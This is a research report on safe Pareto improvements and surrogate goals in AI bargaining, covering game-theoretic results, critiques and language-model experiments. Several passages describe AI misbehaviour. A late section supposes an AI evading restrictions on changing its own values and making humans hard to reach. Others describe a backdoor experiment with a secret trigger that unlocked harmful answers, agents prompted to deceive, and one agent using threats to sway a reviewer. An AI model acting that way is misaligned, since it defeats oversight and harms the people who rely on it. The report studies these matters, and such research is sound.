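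DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that requires players to concede less. Each player names a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one, and a selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the overlap. Player 1 might accept slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player. If Player 2 does the same with slot 2, the best outcome in the overlap is worth 1 to each. If Player 2 also accepts slot 1, Player 1 can still get 3.

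Player 1 can offer this fallback without rewarding stubbornness, because Player 2 gets 1 from it, the same as it would get by conceding slot 1. A more generous offer, such as a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, would be riskier. The toss is worth 2 to each player on average, so if Player 1 were known to accept it, Player 2 could refuse slot 1 and get 2 instead of 1. Player 1 would then get 2 where it might have had 3.

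The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and each player gets a payoff of 1 in the one it likes less. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. They call these lowest payoffs, one for each player, the *Pareto meet minimum*.

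A fixed offer of 1 each could leave Player 1 worse off. If the players would otherwise have settled on a lottery worth 1.5 to Player 1 and 0.5 to Player 2, the selection rule might replace it with the fallback, and Player 1 would lose half a point. Player 1's set must therefore depend on Player 2's program. In this case, it would add only outcomes that give Player 1 at least 1.5 and Player 2 exactly 1.

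The theorem requires that the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read each other's programs exactly. They must be able to reach intermediate payoffs, for instance through lotteries. They must also share a selection rule under which adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as much never makes the result worse for anyone. Sharing a rule is a matter of coordination, like agreeing on a programming language, and neither side gains by holding out for a particular one. Each player must also be certain that the other will not punish it for renegotiating or for adding the fallback.

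The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In the $100 contract game from the start of this report, the worst efficient payoff is $40, so each player would get at least $40 instead of nothing. If the players could divide the $100 in any way, one efficient outcome would give a player nothing, so the guaranteed minimum would be no better than a collapsed deal. The guarantee would still rule out a war that left both sides worse off than surrender.

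The players also cannot count on more than this minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues let them renegotiate for any number of rounds and require an improvement in every round. Even then, the players may end up barely above the minimum, because each expects the other to offer almost everything in the last round and so concedes as little as possible.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out a more serious weakness in the assumption about the fallback. The published program offers the fallback even to an opponent that has become more aggressive. Player 2, which might have accepted slot 1 for fear of getting 0, can now refuse and still get 1, or perhaps 3 if Player 1 gives in. DiGiovanni accepts that the algorithm needs reworking and thinks a conditional offer would fix it, but has not yet confirmed this formally. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the published argument for this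 one is doubtful.

The paper leaves out another reason that agents may punish renegotiation. An agent that examines its opponents in detail can be manipulated through those details, so it might prefer a crude test, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against those that do. DiGiovanni lists this among the objections still to be examined. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument still holds if one side commits first, though this also needs checking.

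### Which improvements are easiest to agree on

Players have less to disagree about with some kinds of SPI than with others. In their experiments on random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also checked how often the two players had different favourite SPIs, taking a player's favourite to be the one with the highest average gain for that player. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

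| Method | Games where both players can gain | Share of these where their favourites differ |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the delegates' goals | 6.4% | 3% |
| Altering the delegates' goals, with side payments | 12.1% | 61% |
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 35% |
| Agreeing on one outcome, with side payments | 10.1% | 53% |
| Token game | 8.1% | 39% |
| Token game with side payments | 13.3% | 63% |

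Side payments let the players transfer gains between them, so they can disagree about how to divide those gains. When the players prefer different SPIs, payments also reduce the share of its best possible gain that a player keeps under a compromise. Altered goals, the method closest to surrogate goals, almost never cause a dispute in these games. The comparison assumes that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. Real parties might hide this or exaggerate how often they expect to win.

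Oesterheld has also argued that the choice of SPI matters less in the threat games that inspired surrogate goals. In those games, any SPI that cannot be safely improved further makes one terrible outcome far less bad. The parties may disagree about the remaining gains, but even the less favoured option is much better than an executed threat.

### A gap in the justification

Even if everyone agrees on a particular SPI, they may have better options. Oesterheld raised this problem in the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and DiGiovanni restates it formally. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof compares the new instructions with only one alternative, telling the delegates to play the original game with their principals' true payoffs. In the Demand Game, this shows that the unarmed game is better than the armed one. But parliaments that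 can alter their commissions' payoffs could give many other instructions, and the proof doesn't show that the unarmed game is better than those.

Bob has the same problem. A surrogate goal is better for him than an unmodified delegate, but if he can rewrite the delegate's goals, he could also make it indifferent to advertisements so that it never gives in. That might go badly if Alice fights back, or very well if she doesn't. Bob can't decide between the two modifications just by knowing that the surrogate goal beats the default.

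As a remedy, Oesterheld proposes adopting the surrogate goal first and only then deciding whether to make other commitments. Suppose Bob's delegate adopts the goal today and considers a policy of never giving in tomorrow. The delegate now minds burnt money as much as it minded advertisements, so it should weigh the policy as it would have without the surrogate goal. Bob no longer has to choose between the surrogate goal and the policy. Whatever the delegate decides about the policy, Bob is better off if any threats Alice carries out are harmless. If Bob chose the policy first, he would know that a surrogate goal would soon protect him, so he could be reckless.

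Renegotiation programs might be another way to close the gap. A player can wrap one around any program it might submit, even a very aggressive one, so no particular default has to be the standard of comparison. This approach still depends on the unresolved assumptions about punishment. Oesterheld's remedy avoids some of these assumptions, but it works only if Bob actually leaves the later decisions to the modified delegate.

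### Plans made in expectation of protection

Vojtěch Kovařík, who has written a detailed critique of SPIs, thinks this condition is often unrealistic. The usual story assumes that principals and delegates behave as if SPIs didn't exist until they use one. Kovařík compares this to a fairy who appears after everyone has chosen a strategy and offers a magical contract that makes the bad outcomes milder. If people know about the fairy beforehand, they may choose different strategies.

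Kovařík's example is a merchant whose caravan passes through bandit country. By default the bandits come armed and the caravan hands over part of its goods. Under the SPI, they come unarmed and the caravan is supposed to react as if they had weapons.

| Payoffs (merchant, bandits) | Armed bandits, no SPI | Unarmed bandits, SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

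If the caravan's orders are fixed, both sides gain by moving from the left column to the right. But the merchant chooses the orders. The bandits do better unarmed whatever the caravan does, and a merchant who realises this will order the caravan to resist, to get 9 rather than 4. The bandits then get −1, although they would have got 3 if nobody had thought of the SPI.

The outcome depends on the wider setting. Bandits who meet the same merchants repeatedly could threaten to take up arms again if the caravan stops giving in. Bandits who can visibly commit in advance would do better to refuse the SPI. If the bandits can leave to farm, which is worth 1 to them, they will, and the merchant will benefit. But if they were rangers who kept the road safe, their departure would hurt the merchant too.

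Kovařík concludes only that SPIs may work less well than the proofs suggest. A principal could make its delegate tougher without leaving any trace, and perhaps without intending to. If clashes now do little harm, tough delegates will tend to do better, and principals may gradually come to prefer them.

Oesterheld replied that this condition was already familiar to proponents of SPIs and that some situations meet it. For example, an agent that immediately changes its own goals will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Two people could also send lawyers to a negotiation and pay them only according to the altered payoffs. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have no reason to listen. Oesterheld conceded that the clients might hire more aggressive lawyers to begin with, though he doubted they could easily identify such lawyers. Kovařík suspected that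 people are better at identifying them than they realise.

Oesterheld also acknowledged a harder case, in which he would hand his resources to an AI system with a surrogate goal in 20 years. He might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train his AI systems. A company that trains its own delegates is closer to this case than to the client choosing a lawyer, because it can adjust their toughness directly and over a long period.

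### Two conditions on demands

A party that expects an SPI to make conflict less harmful may start with a higher demand, even though the SPI doesn't raise anyone's demands by itself. Insurance can similarly encourage people to take risks because someone else covers the loss. Other parties will hesitate to take part if an SPI has this effect. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure them, though the names and definitions are provisional.

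*Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. Suppose an agent expects its rival to use an SPI and demands 60 percent of some resource. If it keeps to that demand even when the rival stays out, it satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the rival would stay out, it violates foreknowledge independence. If the rival then stays out and demands half, the prospect of an SPI has caused a real conflict.

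Participation independence is the easier condition to satisfy. Renegotiation programs meet it when players submit them independently, because they make the same opening demands of everyone. Participation independence and the assumptions about punishment are together enough to make each player willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, although some researchers consider it important.

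The caravan example suggests why they might be right. The merchant and the bandits choose at the same time, so the order to resist cannot depend on whether the bandits take part, and participation independence holds. Once the merchant has given that order, the bandits also prefer the SPI, since −1 is better than −2. Yet they are worse off than if SPIs had never existed. Without SPIs, a merchant who knew that the bandits would come armed would tell the caravan to give in. Foreknowledge independence would require the same order under the SPI, and both sides would get 4. This condition extends Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal be neutral towards the threatener to decisions made long before any threat.

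It also supports Oesterheld's advice that a delegate should adopt the surrogate goal before its demands are set. The delegate then sets the demands itself and has something to lose from a surrogate threat. If the principal sets them first, knowing that the delegate will later adopt the surrogate goal, the principal has nothing to lose from such a threat and may demand too much.

### The risk of locking SPIs out

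In CLR's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, since the benefits are large and every party shares them. The worry is *lock-out*, where an earlier decision removes the option of using an SPI or the incentive to use it. Early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might hastily make commitments incompatible with any SPI. They might also set their demands too early, leaving others no reason to take part. Because the conditions are still uncertain, people could cause lock-out without noticing.

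Some readers of the agenda doubted that the problem needs human attention. One asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't solve it themselves. DiGiovanni replied that systems that are skilled at other tasks may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and that a later, wiser system may be unable to undo an earlier commitment. Another reader argued that agents with a good decision theory could adopt a policy that makes threats against them unprofitable. DiGiovanni thinks this doesn't help if the threatener has already committed itself, believing that its target would use some other policy.

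Oesterheld has expressed some sympathy for a different reason to put SPIs aside, which is that researchers should work mainly on the foundations of decision theory and game theory. On this view, if that work succeeds, AI systems will find SPIs or something better, and if it fails, adding SPIs by hand won't help. Kovařík asked CLR for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should be useful. The agenda does include a plan to collect scenarios of lock-out and turn them into a short checklist for AI systems and their overseers. CLR also wants to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort, and to test how current models reason about SPIs. It hopes to hand some open theoretical questions to AI research assistants, although DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at this kind of reasoning.

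In the agenda's main example of lock-out, developers who worry about misalignment sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval, so the surviving system can never adopt a surrogate goal, however useful one might be in later conflicts. DiGiovanni suggests an exception when the change is a surrogate goal and the system cannot possibly consult humans, and thinks this would add only minimal risk of misalignment.

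That may be too optimistic. The AI system would have to judge whether both conditions hold when nobody could check. A system that wanted to escape its restrictions could describe some other change as a surrogate goal, and it would have a reason to make humans hard to reach. Even a well-meaning system might mistake a broken connection for a catastrophe. The exception would apply throughout the system's life but help only in a rare disaster. DiGiovanni warns that measures against lock-out could have large harmful side effects, which is one reason the agenda concentrates on narrow failures of reasoning. Developers could reduce the danger by approving in advance a specific surrogate goal and a test for human absence that the system cannot influence, but they would then need to anticipate which goal would be suitable.

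## Experiments on language models

Developers can approve a surrogate goal in advance only if they know how to give one to an AI system. Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on how to do this, using language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would respond to the corresponding default threat, and to behave as before in every other situation.

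### The threat scenarios

GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants him to pay for a listing in its online directory. In the default threat, ScamCo will spend a stated sum spreading damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate threat, it will burn the same sum of its own money. Every scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener promises to do something nobody minds, such as spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The model must recommend either giving in or ignoring the threat.

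Untreated models were poor test subjects. In early trials, some seemed never to give in, which would mean they already treated default and pointless threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as readily as with default threats. The researchers suspect that this comes from the training text, where a threat that looks pointless usually has a reason. For example, someone who threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves probably knows that the target would hate it.

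To get more varied behaviour, the researchers wrote a long prompt that told the models to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. This prompt therefore partly shaped the models' "default" behaviour. For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers and counted how often the model gave in.

### Four ways to add the goal

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model in a prompt, ask it to adopt one, and show it how to tell surrogate threats from other situations.

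The second method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on example answers. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In the most direct version, they collected the model's answers to default threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. This worked surprisingly well, even though the answers never mentioned surrogate goals. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers than from those of GPT-4, a stronger model.

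The third method split the task into steps, each with a fresh prompt:

1. The model decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that it contains the default threat instead.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if it found no surrogate threat.

In David's case, the model would read that ScamCo threatens to burn money, rewrite this as a threat to spread rumours, and then advise David about the rumours. The third prompt does not mention the surrogate threat, so if the first two steps are right, the model must respond as it would have by default. With a single prompt, the model could notice that burning money does not harm David and be less inclined to give in.

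The fourth method was the same procedure with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

### How close the models came

The target is a probability. If a model gives in to the rumours 70 percent of the time, it should also give in 70 percent of the time when ScamCo threatens to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues measured the error as the average over all scenarios of

(p_surrogate − p_default)²

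where p_default is the probability of giving in to the default threat before any treatment, and p_surrogate is the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards. A model that gave in 60 percent of the time instead of 70 would score 0.01 on that scenario.

With only 20 samples, chance alone produces an apparent error. If both true probabilities were 50 percent, the squared difference between the two sample averages would still average 0.025, as if the model were off by 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of what chance contributes. A perfect method then scores zero on average and sometimes slightly below.

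Fine-tuning came closest to the target, and the three-step procedure was nearly as close. The simple prompt did much worse. It also changed how models responded to default threats, while the other methods barely did. This matters if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, because Bob's delegate should then behave as if Bob had never added the goal.

The small gap between the two best methods is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5, the only model the researchers fine-tuned, often refused to rewrite threats in the three-step procedure. As a result, the procedure produced valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

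### Side effects

A delegate with a surrogate goal should not waste its principal's resources on preventing money from burning when nobody has made a threat, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To check whether models do this, the researchers built another 1,216 scenarios without threats. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one describing a bush fire as "threatening" a house full of cash.

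| Method | Match with default responses | Approximate shift in non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Simple prompt, written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% |

The last column shows how much the probability of saving the money changed from its original value. The fine-tuned models in this test also received the simple prompt, which may account for part of their 9 percent. The three-step procedure has an advantage here because a text without a surrogate threat reaches the final step unchanged.

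The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores.

Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure. It gives up very little accuracy compared with fine-tuning and disturbs other behaviour less.

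### What the experiment leaves open

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes in detecting and rewriting threats. But a model that rarely gives in would pass the test trivially, and newer models may be more alert to pressure. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent pressed another for a favourable review. When the reviewer received a threat and still rejected the work, it named the coercion in 80 percent of cases.

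The yes-or-no answer also removes a difficulty that real delegates would face. Bob might respond to negative advertisements with a positive campaign of his own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A default threat might also involve a third company that the surrogate threat does not. In such cases, the researchers would have to decide on the right response before they could train a model to give it.

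The experiment's scenarios fix the threat in advance, so nobody plays Alice, the threatener, and decides whether to switch from advertisements to burning money. The experiment therefore tests only the delegate's behavior, not whether a threatener would find the surrogate goal credible. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract from a delegate with each kind of threat.

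It is also debatable whether the three-step procedure creates a goal. The model that gives the final answer still responds to rumours and advertisements as it did before, and the surrounding code makes the system act as if it had a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this can be enough, because a delegate doesn't need to change its preferences broadly if it becomes as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to an equally harmful default threat.

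However, Oesterheld's remedy for the gap in the justification of surrogate goals also requires a delegate that already cares about burnt money when it decides how tough to be. If someone asked the three-step delegate to choose a bargaining policy, the procedure would find no threat to rewrite and pass the question on unchanged. A delegate that knew about the procedure could then choose a reckless policy, since it would have nothing to lose from surrogate threats. Fine-tuning might give a delegate a goal that also affects such choices, but the experiment trained and tested only responses to threats that someone had already made.

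### Tests of cooperation

Surrogate goals limit the damage when bargaining fails. Other experiments test how well language models cooperate in the first place. In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced a dataset intended to measure this and was preparing to submit the work to a machine-learning venue, along with methods for generating test cases automatically. By 2025, CLR's empirical research had shifted mainly to how narrow training can give a model a malicious persona.

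The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a public test, the Concordia contest, at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), which Clifton co-authored, reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which all had to use Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The teams therefore competed through the code they wrote around the model, for instance to give it a memory or do its arithmetic.

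The agents haggled over prices, chose pubs with friends, organised strikes and negotiated an alliance between two villages under threat from raiders. In a fifth setting, a reality show, they played games such as Chicken. The final round used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Sometimes the group consisted mostly of copies of a team's agent, and sometimes the agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents. These could be stubborn, naively generous or cooperative only towards those that cooperated.

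The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

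These scores mostly reflect capability. Smith and colleagues saw agents do badly both because they were selfish and because they lost track of their tasks. Some teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so their agents may have overfitted to them. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what delegates can do in 2026.

### Models that read each other's programs

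The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues require players who can read each other's programs exactly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They used 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

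A model had to read a program that plays a strategy and predict whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. Many of the strategies are famous, so the researchers also tested versions of the programs with the comments removed and every name in the code replaced by a random string.

| Model | Accuracy on original code | Accuracy with names scrambled |
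|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2, prompted to reason step by step | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to reason step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to reason step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, no such prompt | 40.2% | 41.5% |

This test measures capability. The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models follow the logic of the code and don't just recognise a well-known name. Even so, the best of them misjudged about one program in eight, although the question was easy and the opponent completely predictable. Programs that make random choices were harder to judge. Newer models may make far fewer of these errors, but a delegate would also face programs written to mislead it.

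In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write the programs itself. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model each submitted a program, then saw the result and the other's code before writing the next one. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each copy had instructions to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where that helped.

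The programs matched the instructions. Copies with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes borrowed the opponent's ideas. Copies with the deceptive instruction tried most often to exploit the opponent, and only they made much use of feints. All three types scored best against cooperative partners, who lost a moderate amount to the other two types. Because every copy was the same model, Kimi K2, these differences come from the prompt and are little evidence of any disposition of the model.

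The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they could rely on their opponents' past behavior. SPIs may have to work in a single high-stakes negotiation with no such history. The first round is closer to that situation, but the agents knew they could revise their programs later.

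### Training against spite

Training can change a model's behaviour even when the prompt contains no instruction to behave differently. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, made language-model agents opportunistic, while an adapted method trained them to cooperate in a way that is hard to exploit.

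A spiteful agent, unlike an opportunistic one, harms others even when it gains nothing by it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied how training might produce spite, in work it had not published by the end of 2025. One project trained models on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, so a model might learn to seek either its own gain or its opponent's loss. The difference would appear only later, in situations where harming others brings no benefit.

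There seems to be no published experiment on training spite out of a model. The closest work is a project on whether developers can make a misaligned model less harmful even if they can't align it, which Stastny presented in *Plan B* (2025) while employed at CLR. The researchers trained three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to give useful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, but only when a secret trigger appeared. They then trained the models without the trigger to prefer a refusal over a useless answer and a useless answer over a useful one.

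When the trigger returned, the models gave far fewer highly harmful answers. Ordinary safety training, which taught only that refusing is better than giving a useful answer, had barely any effect. The models refused somewhat less often in general, but their extra answers were rarely useful.

Stastny mentioned reducing spite as a possible follow-up but had no plans to pursue it. The analogous experiment would teach a model that pursuing its own goals without malice is better than pursuing them spitefully, even if the developers want neither. However, a secret trigger that researchers install may be much easier to influence than a goal that a model develops by itself.

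### Testing for lock-out

In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to test for a narrower problem than spite. It would search for cases where a model endorses a commitment that unwisely rules out SPIs, or fails to think of SPIs where they matter. Outside participants at a February workshop had urged CLR to test for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to future ones. A model trained to avoid ruling out SPIs might also put off commitments that would have supported one.

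A separate benchmark will track which parts of SPI research AI systems can do alone and where they should check with a human. CLR's anecdotal impression is that current models reason poorly about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, but help with some conceptual tasks. The benchmark should eventually replace this impression with measurements. CLR intends to keep it private for now, partly because training on it could improve models' conceptual reasoning more generally.

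According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had by the summer posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The research benchmark was still unfinished. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for further tests, gives a rough idea of which failures count as unambiguous, and invites collaborators. CLR had very few people for this work and scheduled a four-week online course for August to find more.
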